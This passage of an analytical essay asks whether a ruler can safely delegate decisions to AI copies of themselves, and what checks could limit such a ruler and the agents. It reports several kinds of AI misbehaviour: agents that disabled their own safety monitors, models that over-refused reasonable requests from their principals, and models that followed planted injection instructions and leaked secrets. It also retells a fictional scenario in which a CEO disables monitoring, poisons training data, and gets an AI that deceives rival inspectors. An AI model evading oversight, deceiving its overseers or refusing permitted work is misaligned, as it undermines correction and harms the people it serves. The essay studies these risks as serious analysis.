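A panel of k independent judges has an error variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, k is 1,000 ÷ 900.1, or about 1.1. The thousand copies together typically miss by 1.9 sacks, hardly better than one copy. Adding more copies barely helps, because k can never exceed 1/ρ.

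Three human judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. If each is as accurate as a copy, together they typically miss by about 1.4 sacks. They would still slightly outperform the thousand copies if each typically missed by 2.7 sacks instead of 2. The copies' correlation of 0.9 is an assumption. The actual figure depends on how much of a copy's error comes from the saved state and the underlying model, rather than from chance details such as the order in which it read the evidence.

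A panel of copies is also poor at correcting mistakes on appeal, because it comes from the same saved state as the copy that made the first decision. If the village's first grant was 3 sacks too small, and the panel's errors correlate at 0.9 with the first copy's, the panel's award will on average be 2.7 sacks too small. If human judges heard the appeal instead, and their errors correlated at only 0.2 with the first copy's, their award would on average be 0.6 sacks too small. The villagers might accept a unanimous verdict from a thousand copies as final, although it gives them little more information than the first decision did.

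Judges copied from different people would help more. Shulman suggests something similar for treaties between states that distrust each other. Each state contributes copies from its own line to a joint inspection team, and each inspector has its own way to alert the world to a violation. If an appeal panel had 333 copies from each of three people, with correlations of 0.9 between copies of the same person and 0.2 between copies of different people, its effective number of independent judges would be 2.3. But the ruler would have to appoint judges that decide cases differently than the ruler would.

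### Loyal AI and the seizure of power

Loyal AI could also help someone take power they do not yet have. Coups have always needed followers, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could give its systems hidden loyalties, so that they pass every safety test but serve that person once the army relies on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

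AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a fictional story about hidden loyalties. It assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that developers can give AI the goals they intend, and that nobody can reliably check afterwards which goals an AI has. By July 2027, AI systems do most of the company's research. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses no request and keeps no record of conversations. He tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs to disable the monitoring. His copies of the model then alter the training data for the company's AIs. The next system appears to follow the company's rules, but its real goal is to serve him.

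The government sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, too late to matter. The loyal system passes its loyalty to its successor, which helps persuade the government to merge rival projects into one. When the rivals' AIs examine the successor for hidden loyalties, it deceives them. It hides weaknesses in the code for autonomous weapons and makes the chief executive look good on social media. Without having to stage a coup, he ends up with the real power, like a Japanese shogun, while a president keeps the title.

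The project's members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They also think that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent this, and that any one company would find it harder to act alone if others were close behind.

Two of the story's assumptions conflict. If nobody can check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't either, so he can't tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him and will turn on him later. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that a human coup would make such a betrayal much easier, because the person behind it has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it.

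A ruler also has to worry that the engineers who build the copies could make them secretly loyal to the engineers. Such copies might settle every petition as the ruler would and still obey the engineers during a coup, so no number of petitions would reveal the loyalty. Inspecting the training data might not reveal it either. AI Futures Project points to experiments in which one model passed preferences to another through data that seemed unrelated to them, provided both came from the same underlying model. It is unknown whether such a method could transmit a lasting loyalty. In selectorate theory, the engineers who can retrain the copies are now the ruler's winning coalition.

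### When a state no longer needs its people

The state could stop serving people even if nobody plotted to take it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they need them. States need skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, so they have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Once AI does most of the work and produces most of the revenue, those reasons weaken. An AI security force can also put down a protest without soldiers who might sympathise with the protesters.

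This could happen through many sensible decisions. AI officials would be cheaper and faster, and if the state controlled them, they would not take bribes or build up power of their own. Each ministry would have a reason to replace its staff. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend is not enough, because the designers' incentives would have changed.

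Suppose a village pays 100 sacks of grain a year in tax, and a relief grant of 40 sacks would keep it alive after a flood. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the villagers has a reason to send the grain. If machines farm the ruler's own land and fill the granary, the ruler no longer needs the tax, and an indifferent ruler has no reason to send the grant. A benevolent ruler would send it in both cases, but the villagers now depend entirely on that benevolence (premise 1), because the ruler's self-interest no longer protects them.

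The closest existing examples are states funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, which can depend less on their citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a government's revenue sources partly determine how it responds to the threat of revolution. The government may restrict freedom of assembly so that people can't organise, or offer more public goods to satisfy them.

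But states also look after people for reasons other than needing them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many states support people who will never be able to work or fight. Institutions and moral beliefs can outlast the conditions that produced them. It is unclear how long they would last if nearly everyone became unnecessary to the state, because that has never happened.

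### What the ruler's dependence is worth

Officials can obstruct good orders as well as bad ones. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to lose office sooner than those who rely on favours. A benevolent ruler who wants to move grain from landlords' estates to starving villages may be blocked by army commanders who are the landlords' cousins. Copies would deliver the grain, an advantage that is greatest where the existing officials come from a narrow elite.

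Whether officials do more good than harm by obstructing orders depends mainly on how bad the worst orders are. Suppose a ruler gives 100 major orders, of which 95 each do 1 unit of good and five each do 30 units of harm. If officials block a fifth of the good orders and three of the bad ones, they prevent 90 units of harm and 19 units of good. If each bad order does only 5 units of harm, they prevent 15 units of harm and still block 19 units of good, so the country would be better off with obedient copies. A ruler with supreme power can give very harmful orders, which is a reason to keep officials who might refuse.

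Human officials often fail to block even the worst orders. In May 1980, South Korean soldiers killed at least 166 protesters in the city of Gwangju. Jang (2025), in *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*, writes that every Korean schoolchild learns about the killings, and credits that lesson with helping soldiers and lawmakers to resist in 2024. If so, human soldiers can become a better safeguard from one generation to the next, whereas an army restored from one saved state would learn nothing from its crimes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states staffed by people have committed genocide, but reply that those states still relied on people, and that this dependence eventually brought down the ones that failed to meet basic human needs.

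Copies of a ruler who would never fire on a crowd might have refused to shoot in Gwangju, where human soldiers obeyed. But if the ruler were willing to fire, the copies would be too, and the crowd would lose the limited, unreliable protection that a human army offers under either kind of ruler.

Rivals with their own AI could also restrain the ruler, by exposing a hidden loyalty or making the losses from a war of conquest too heavy. But competition also pushes states to replace people sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep human soldiers and officials to fall behind those that hand more power to AI, so a ruler who wanted to keep human officials might feel forced to replace them. A rival that also did not need the villagers would have little reason to defend them.

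## How a ruler can limit and test the agents

When copies replace officials, the ruler loses the people who might have reported a colleague for misusing an order. Premise 5, that someone can notice and correct a failure, then depends on checks the ruler arranges in advance. These checks can protect the ruler from copies that depart from the ruler's judgement, but nearly all of them will find no problem when the ruler is wrong and the copies are faithful.

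### What goes into a mandate

A mandate records the limits of a copy's authority. Suppose one copy handles flood relief in a northern district under a mandate with five terms.

| Term | What the mandate states | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Grain for flooded villages, and no orders to soldiers | The copy accepts a false report of a flood |
| Duration | One year | The copy goes wrong in the second week |
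| Spending limit | 40 sacks per village and 2,500 in all | The copy wastes grain within the limits |
| Duty to ask | Approval needed above 25 sacks | The copy gives 15 sacks to a village that needs 30, so it never has to ask |
| Withdrawal | The ruler or the treasurer can end the mandate at any time | Neither of them hears that anything is wrong |

Limits on each copy can still allow a large total error. If every copy gives 25 sacks per petition where the ruler would have given 20, each stays within its mandate, but over 999,000 petitions they give away about 5 million sacks too many. Copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes, so the ruler also needs to limit the total they give away.

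Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes withdrawing an agent's mandate, which ends its authority, from shutting it down, which ends its operation, and notes that different people may hold the two powers. The ruler might withdraw a copy's mandate while the engineers leave it running, and a granary keeper who had not heard the news would go on filling its orders. The ruler therefore has to tell the granary as well as the copy. The law on human agents recognises the same problem. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, an agent whose actual authority has ended keeps its apparent authority for as long as outsiders reasonably believe it is still authorised.

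If a copy's mandate lets it release forty sacks of grain, the ruler can trust it to obey or have separate software at the granary block the forty-first. The software is safer only if the copies can't change it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), two of the company's agents disabled or weakened their monitoring during coding jobs, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether they were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

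### The duties of a human agent

No mandate covers every case, so the law also places general duties on anyone who acts for someone else. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal. An agent has to read instructions as the principal would wish when it acts, rather than decide what would be best for the principal, as a trustee would. That duty supports sending 20 sacks to the merged villages despite the order to send 10.

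An agent must act loyally, for the principal's benefit, in everything connected with the job. It must keep the principal's confidences and stay within its actual authority, meaning what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, adds that an agent must take reasonable care and tell the principal every fact that matters to the principal's interests.

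Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to an act that would otherwise be disloyal only if the agent first discloses the important facts and the consent covers a specific act or a type of act that both could expect. A ruler who signs a general permission has therefore not consented to everything the copies later do.

A principal can sue a human agent who breaks these duties. A copy has no money to pay damages, so the ruler has to prevent breaches or catch them early.

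### How well AI agents keep these duties

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned five duties into automatic checks. Language models negotiated refunds, rents and similar deals for a simulated principal. Each model had a minimum it was not allowed to go below and a higher figure at which it could accept an offer alone. Between the two, it had to ask the principal first. The other side bargained by fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent.

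| Duty | What Liu measured | Result for 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepting less than the principal's minimum | 1 to 26% of negotiations |
| Obedience to actual authority | Accepting an offer or sharing a protected document without the required approval | 2 to 23% of negotiations |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the principal's minimum | 2 to 80% of negotiations |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side had not offered | 0 to 27% of negotiations |
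| Diligence | Failing to take the matter higher when an institution would not budge | 44% of such cases on average |

The best model got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 75 per cent of negotiations, and the worst did so in 6 per cent. A simple program that followed careful rules managed 92 per cent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test worked. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent involved a breach. A ruler who judged copies by the number of petitions they settled would count the agreements with breaches as successes.

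The models often revealed the principal's minimum, even when they accepted nothing lower. The opponent in Liu's test then offered exactly that amount and would not improve the offer. When the careful program added one sentence revealing the minimum, it lost everything it would otherwise have gained above that amount. A copy buying relief grain from a landlord could make the same mistake by mentioning the most the ruler would pay.

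In negotiations where the principal changed the mandate by raising the minimum after the third turn, 13 per cent of the agreements made afterwards met only the old minimum. Liu also tested software that blocked unauthorised steps. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but Liu tried it on only one model. It did not stop that model from revealing secrets, because it did not check the messages.

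Some models also followed instructions planted in messages from the other side. Gemma-4-12B, for example, gave out a customer's passport number and address in response to a request disguised as an automated compliance check. Across the 17 models, such instructions worked in 5 to 57 per cent of cases. Similarly, a villager could disguise an instruction in a petition as an order from the palace.

Liu tested open models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included two stronger commercial models in *Loyal Agents*, although newer ones exist by late 2026. They measured how much of the principal's sensitive information an opponent could work out from a reply, giving more weight to more damaging facts. The figure was 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 per cent for GPT-5.5. In a separate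 test with manipulative material, such as invented endorsements, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the right option 88 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 84 per cent of the time.

An agent can also be too guarded. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models and counted it as a failure when a model refused a reasonable request from its own principal. Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of tests, but three failed in 54 to 75 per cent, mostly by refusing. A copy that behaved like these three might not tell a village when its grain was due, in order to keep the ruler's plans secret.

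Li and Shi found that the instructions and training they tried reduced either leaks or refusals only by increasing the other, and they argued that this trade-off was a structural limit. Huang and colleagues later trained a small model against an opponent that tried to extract secrets, and tested it on Li and Shi's benchmark. Leaks fell from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent, and failures to follow the principal's instructions fell from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent. The trade-off therefore looks more like a weakness of the earlier methods than a structural limit.

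None of these agents was a copy of a particular person. The ruler has to test likeness separately from the five duties, because an agent could fulfil all five and still grant 18 sacks where the ruler would grant 20. Conversely, an accurate copy of an indiscreet ruler might reveal secrets just as the ruler does.

### Testing copies on the ruler's own petitions

The ruler already decides a thousand petitions a year, so most of the test takes no extra time. A copy rules on the same files, and neither it nor the ruler sees the other's rulings until both have finished. The petitions have to be new, because a copy may have learned the rulings on old ones from the archive. They also have to be chosen at random, because a test on only the most interesting petitions would measure the copy on work it will never do.

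*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends running this kind of test on cases kept back from the copy, with comparable information for the person and the copy. It also recommends comparing the copy with an agent that knows the person's preferences but does not try to reproduce their judgement. The measured fidelity of present copies suggests also comparing the copy with the ruler's own consistency and with a copy of an average person. To measure consistency, the ruler could decide 100 of the petitions again some months later, which would take 25 working days.

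Suppose the ruler repeats 90 per cent of those rulings. On the full thousand, the ruler's copy matches the ruler 84 per cent of the time, and the average person's copy does so 80 per cent of the time. The ruler's copy therefore closes only 4 of the 10 percentage points between the average person's copy and the ruler's own consistency.

The 200 petitions on which the ruler and the average person's copy disagreed deserve the closest look, because these are the only ones for which the ruler needs a copy of their own mind. If the ruler's copy got 70 of these right but got wrong 30 other petitions that the average person's copy got right, the gain is 40 petitions, or the same 4 points. A test on only 100 petitions would reduce the 70 and 30 to 7 and 3, and ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The ruler should also record the size of each error in sacks.

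When a ruler gives two different rulings on the same petition, somebody should record why. The copy needs no change if the ruler was tired the first time, but it is out of date if the ruler has changed their mind. Xu and colleagues advise recording such changes of mind. They also advise scoring the copy's agreement with the person separately from the quality of its work, because a faithful copy can repeat the person's mistake.

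This test catches copies that misread the ruler, but it misses a copy with a hidden loyalty to its engineers and gives little warning of how copies might mishandle new kinds of petition.

### What a clean audit proves

Once the copies are at work, the ruler can read a random sample of their rulings and mark as wrong any that the ruler would not have made. Suppose the ruler reads 300, which takes 75 working days, and finds none wrong.

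If a share p of all the rulings is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen rulings are all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of rulings are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so a ruler who finds no errors in the sample can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Even so, up to about 10,000 rulings in a million petitions could be wrong.

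Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the ruler would have to read 3,000 rulings without finding an error, which would take all of the ruler's time for three years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, gives the same rule but recommends first checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If the ruler reads only a copy's summary of each petition and so notices half the errors, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. The ruler should therefore read the village's original petitions.

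Random samples are poor at finding rare errors, however grave. Suppose 100 of the year's petitions ask for soldiers to clear families off disputed land, and the copies wrongly grant all 100. A random sample of 300 out of 999,000 petitions has only a 3 per cent chance of including even one of them, so the ruler would most likely not find out about the wrongful evictions from the audit.

The ruler can find these errors in the same 75 days by reading all 100 petitions about soldiers, where the stakes are higher, and a random 200 of the others. The upper limit on the error rate among the others rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, a small loss of precision in return for checking every eviction. If there were too many grave petitions to read, reading a random half would often be enough. If 10 of the 100 rulings were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all 10 less than once in a thousand audits.

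Someone other than the copies has to decide which petitions are grave, because a copy that mistakes an eviction for a quarrel about a fence will label it routine. The ruler could sort petitions by facts that do not depend on a copy's opinion, such as how many people live on the land and whether soldiers would move. This sorting still misses a grave case that looks trivial, such as a request to mend a sluice gate that would flood the next village. The random part of the sample gives a small chance of finding such a case.

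Either kind of audit is a weak guide to how the copies will rule next year. The calculation holds even if the copies make the same errors, as long as the sample is drawn from all their rulings. But if a new kind of petition arrives in the spring, all 10,000 copies may misjudge it in the same week, and last year's clean audit will not have included any petitions of that kind.

### Expiry and renewal

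If a copy's mandate ends on a fixed date, the ruler has to compare the copy with the ruler's present views before extending the mandate. This catches gradual drift in either the copy or the ruler. The term should be much shorter than the time a copy takes to drift badly, which is still unknown. Expiry does not protect against a copy that fails suddenly mid-term.

Renewal can easily become a formality. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 mandates would take the ruler 208 eight-hour days. The ruler could instead test a few of the copies made from one saved state, then renew all of them together. But if every mandate ended on the same day and the ruler was ill, no village would receive grain. Ending about 190 mandates a week, or naming in advance who takes over the petitions, would avoid this.

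Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a digital authorisation with an end date, tied to a responsible person. A granary could check it and turn away a copy whose term had ended. They also propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier record to detect whether someone had secretly replaced the underlying model. That comparison would miss a copy that had been disloyal from the start, because its behaviour would not change.

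A copy that takes over from another needs the full mandate. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which limits on an agent's work disappeared when the agent passed the work to another. If the old copy writes down only that the district receives up to 40 sacks per village, the new copy may never learn that it has to ask before giving more than 25.

### Passing unusual cases upwards

In Ferreira's account, an agent with a standing mandate should choose between acting, asking, waiting, passing a matter on and deliberately doing nothing. A copy that receives the first petition about emulated villagers should pass it to the ruler. But a ruler who sets aside half the year for such cases has time for only 500, or about one petition in 2,000.

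With so few places, the copies need to recognise which cases are unusual, but a copy that misunderstands a case may still be confident about it. Liu's models often failed to escalate a matter even when the only difficulty was an institution that refused to act. The ruler can supplement the copies' judgement with software that automatically passes on any petition that differs greatly from those in the archive, or that two copies decide differently after reading the evidence in different orders. This would catch unfamiliar and uncertain cases, but miss ordinary-looking petitions that all the copies get wrong in the same way.

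### Starting with decisions the ruler can reverse

The ruler can first delegate decisions that are easy to undo, such as postponing a tax, and leave those that are hard to undo, such as demolishing a dam, for later. If an audit finds a month later that a copy wrongly postponed a tax, the ruler can reinstate it. Starting with 100 copies also limits the damage, because together they decide only 10,000 petitions in the first year.

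The ruler has to judge whether a decision is reversible by what happens to the village. If a village is refused grain, people may starve before the ruler can reverse the decision and send the sacks the next month. Sending 40 sacks to a village that needed 20 is much easier to put right, because the ruler can reduce next year's grant.

Starting the copies on decisions that can be undone lets the ruler catch errors that soon become visible. It does not catch harm that builds up through many small steps, such as a tax postponed every year until the district cannot pay for its flood defences. A good record on taxes is also weak evidence that the copies would manage dams well, because the ruler will have seen them make only decisions that someone could undo.

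### Reviewers built on other minds

Because copies of the ruler share blind spots, a useful reviewer has to differ from them. One kind of reviewer works from the ruler's archive but runs on another company's model, so it can catch errors that come from the copies' model, such as a bias towards privacy. Another kind reproduces the judgement of a different person, perhaps a minister who worked with the ruler for years.

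Suppose 1 per cent of the copies' rulings are wrong, or 9,990 in a year. A reviewer flags 80 per cent of these, but also flags 5 per cent of the correct rulings. Only 14 per cent of the roughly 57,400 flagged rulings are then wrong. The ruler cannot read them all, but would find about 42 errors by reading 300 of them, compared with 3 in 300 rulings chosen at random. The ruler still needs to read some random rulings to find errors that the reviewer misses.

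Li and Shi gave 60 transcripts to three AI judges, two built on Anthropic's models and one on OpenAI's. All three agreed every time on whether the agent had failed its principal, but Li and Shi had chosen transcripts with an obvious answer. When Huang and colleagues replaced their judge with one from another company, the agents' scores changed but their ranking stayed the same. AI reviewers may therefore be better at identifying the worst copies than at measuring how bad they are.

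Those judges had an easier task than the ruler's reviewers would, because they could check a conversation against a written list of secrets and instructions. The reviewers would have no list showing how many sacks the ruler would have sent. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may share some errors.

A reviewer modelled on the minister will sometimes flag a ruling that matches the ruler's judgement, because the minister would have thought the ruler was wrong. Such a flag is a false alarm if the ruler is looking only for unfaithful copies.

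## How others can limit the ruler and the agents

The objections a ruler dismisses as false alarms may be the ones the villages need most. Suppose the ruler distrusts petitions in a minority language and gives the villages that send them two fewer sacks than others. Agents that copy the ruler faithfully will do the same, and the ruler's audits will find no errors, so only someone other than the ruler can correct the unfair treatment.

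### Limits the ruler can lift

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign's own laws cannot restrain the sovereign. Whoever can make a law can repeal it, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A ruler's promise never to seize a village's whole harvest therefore reliably protects the village only if somebody else can stop the ruler from cancelling it, and then the ruler's power is no longer undivided.

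The ruler can lift some limits only slowly or in public. South Korea's lawmakers needed only a few hours to end martial law in 2024, so even a day's delay can protect people from a rash order. But a patient ruler can wait, as the Chinese leadership did in 1989 while it replaced the general who would not march on Beijing.

### Why a benevolent ruler might accept a limit

A government can do better by giving up some of its choices, even if it wants the best for everyone. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But people know that the government will build dams to protect any houses there, so they build them, and the government has to pay for the dams. If the government could commit itself to building no dams, people wouldn't build the houses and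 it would avoid the expense.

The same problem arises with taxes. Suppose a village could use 30 sacks of grain to dig an irrigation ditch that would produce 100 more. A kind ruler would then take 80 of those 100 sacks for hungrier villages. The village expects to lose 10 sacks overall, so it doesn't dig. If the ruler could take no more than half of the extra grain, the village would dig the ditch and gain 20 sacks, and the hungrier villages would get 50. Faithful copies of the ruler would not help, because they would take the 80 sacks too.

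Economists call a promise credible if others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), argued that English kings before the revolution of 1688 could not borrow much because they could always refuse to repay. Parliament then gained control of public money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, so limits on the king had made the state stronger. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, which suggests that lenders were slow to trust the new arrangement.

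A ruler whose machines grow all the grain does not need villagers to dig ditches or lend money, so this reason for accepting limits becomes weaker. The ruler's doubt about their own future character is still a reason to accept them. Suppose a limit blocks 5 units of good a year if the ruler stays benevolent, and prevents 100 units of harm a year if the ruler becomes cruel. The limit is worth accepting if the chance of becoming cruel is more than 5 ÷ 105, or about 5 per cent. People tend to underestimate how much they will change, so a ruler may put that chance too low. A ruler who waits for signs of cruelty before accepting the limit may no longer want it once those signs appear.

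Five kinds of check could put such a limit into practice, and each depends on someone whom the ruler might try to control.

| Check | Who operates it | What it needs | How a ruler could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that put the law before orders | Lawmakers, courts and the agents | Law that the ruler does not write alone | Rewrite the law or retrain the agents |
| Developers' rules against seizing power | The company that trains the model | A model that recognises a seizure of power | Take over the company or switch to another model |
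| Separate agents for separate powers | Several developers and institutions | Agents that make different mistakes | Give every post to one developer |
| Public records and appeals to people | Villagers, reporters and judges | Honest records, and agents that carry out judgments | Hide the records or dismiss the judges |
| Fixed terms | Whoever can refuse a renewal | Agents that stop when the term ends | Declare an emergency and extend the term |

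### Agents that put the law before orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments require AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law. Within those laws, the agents would stay loyal to the people they serve, whereas what the paper calls "AI henchmen" would break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights.

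A copy of the ruler that always follows the law is unfaithful on purpose. If the ruler would break the law to seize a village's harvest, this copy would refuse, while a perfectly faithful copy would seize it. In the delegation model, this refusal counts as an error, even though it protects the village.

A supreme ruler also makes the law, so if the ruler can legalise the seizure, the copies will carry it out. Even so, the ruler has to act through law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must meet certain conditions to count as law, such as being general, public and made in advance. Copies that held the ruler to those conditions would refuse a secret order against one village, but they would still enforce a published law that took two sacks from everyone who petitions in the minority language.

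A court that does not share the ruler's mind should have the final say on what the law means. If a law allows seizures "in an emergency", a copy of the ruler will tend to see an emergency wherever the ruler does.

Obeying the law can do great harm. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, American officials had to help slave owners recover people who had escaped. Some officials and many citizens refused, but law-following agents would have sent the people back.

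### Developers' rules against seizing power

Companies that train AI models already set some limits on what those models will do for the powerful. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. It lists a few things Claude must never do, and one is to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. Anthropic explains that people who grabbed power used to need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. That need acted as a check on them, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to act as a similar one.

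To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person holding it gained it by a fair process, whether anyone can still contest or undo it, and whether that person is acting openly. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, covers some of the same ground and rules out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

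These rules fit a coup better than an established ruler, who already holds power. If nobody can contest that power, a model that applied Anthropic's test strictly might refuse to work as a copy. A more lenient model might help the ruler gain more power in small steps. If the ruler disarms one village militia a month for ten years, each order looks like ordinary policing, and a copy that sees only a hundred petitions from one district may never notice the pattern.

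A ruler can also retrain the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overrode the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is old, but anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can keep retraining it until it complies. Engineers who make a behavioural copy by further training may weaken such a rule by accident, so they should test afterwards whether the model still follows it.

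Legislators could try to make these rules compulsory. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that this would be difficult in the United States because regulating the contents of such documents conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Without a law, the check depends on the developer, and a developer that can train the copies to refuse the ruler could also train them to obey the developer.

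### Separate agents for separate powers

James Madison wrote in 1788 that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". Having one group of agents make rules, another apply them and a third hear appeals would separate these powers only formally if all three groups were modelled on the ruler. To separate the powers in practice, the groups would need to reproduce different people's judgement, and preferably run on different developers' models.

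*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests a similar way to prevent anyone from using AI to grab power. Governments could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to all agree to an important plan before it goes ahead. People and other AIs would investigate whether the models were colluding.

The number of models that should have to agree depends on the decision. Suppose each of three models approves 20 per cent of harmful orders and blocks 10 per cent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

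| Rule | Harmful orders that go ahead | Good orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring all three models to agree makes sense for an order to flood a valley, where waiting usually does little harm. It would be a poor rule for sending food to starving villages, because it would block more than a quarter of good shipments. If the three models always made the same mistakes, every voting rule would do only as well as a single model. Models that learn from much of the same text will probably fall between making identical mistakes and making independent ones.

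When Bryson does use AI on a hard question, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. A ruler could similarly give one of the three votes to a foreign model. That model would be less likely to share the ruler's prejudices, but its makers might want the ruler's country to fail.

### Public records and appeals to people

Public records can reveal prejudice that the ruler's audits miss. Suppose grants to villages with similar losses vary by about 4 sacks for reasons unrelated to prejudice, so no single village can tell that prejudice took 2 sacks from its grant. If a reporter compares 100 villages that petitioned in the minority language with 100 that did not, a gap of 2 sacks is about 3.5 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

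The records also need to include the reasons for each ruling, though reasons are easier to fake than the number of sacks. Bryson argues that leaders should reveal where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warns that a chatbot may name a source, but this is no evidence that its answer came from there. People can still check whether the source supports the answer, if someone pays for their time. Similarly, a copy might cite the condition of a village's road when its ruling really came from the ruler's prejudice, but a reader could at least find out whether other villages with bad roads received the same grant.

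Human judges could hear the appeals. If villages appealed against one ruling in twenty, there would be about 50,000 appeals a year, which 50 judges could settle at the ruler's own pace of a thousand petitions a year each. So people can judge the disputed cases even when there are far too many petitions for them to judge every one. But some villages will be too frightened or too poorly informed to appeal, so reporters and neighbouring villages should be able to appeal for them.

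Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, in defence of the proposed American constitution, that courts have "neither force nor will". A judge can award a village 20 sacks of grain, but an agent has to open the granary. If that agent obeys only the ruler, the ruler can ignore the judgment. The appeal therefore works only if the agents put the court's orders before the ruler's and the ruler cannot retrain them.

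### Fixed terms and removal

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic handled some emergencies by appointing a dictator, who held supreme command for a specific task and for at most six months. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally. A fixed term is a weak protection when soldiers will keep obeying the ruler after it ends, and AI agents that are faithful copies of the ruler would do the same.

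A ruler who controls the legislature can lawfully abolish term limits. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two.

A stronger arrangement would have the copies stop working unless other people renew their authority. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret key into parts so that, for example, any five of nine holders can rebuild it while four learn nothing about it. If the copies needed a new key every year, the ruler would have to persuade five of the nine holders to supply their parts. Any five could end the copies' rule by refusing, without first having to defeat an army.

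The key holders might not dare to refuse if refusing would close every granary the next morning, so food relief needs a separate key. The ruler could also threaten the holders or order the copies to rewrite their own software. The arrangement works only if neither the copies nor the ruler's engineers can change the lock.

### Whether agents should have a conscience

All these checks become stronger if the agents refuse to take part in serious wrongs. But a perfectly faithful copy has only the ruler's conscience. An agent that would refuse an order the ruler sincerely believes is right must have got the values behind that refusal from somewhere else, which makes it a less faithful copy.

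Agents that drift may sometimes seem to act on conscience. The coding agents failed their principals when they gradually stopped obeying rules that went against privacy. Yet if a ruler ordered copies to record what every family says at dinner, the families would welcome the same drift. Whether drift protects people or endangers them depends on whether the model's values are better than the ruler's.

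The choice is not only between obeying and rebelling, because an agent can also refuse and do nothing more.

| | The agent obeys | The agent may refuse | The agent may act against the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler is wrong and the agent is right | The soldiers seize the harvest | The village keeps its harvest unless the ruler finds another agent | The agent removes a bad ruler |
| The ruler is right and the agent is wrong | The village gets its grain | The grain arrives late, or never | The agent removes a good ruler |

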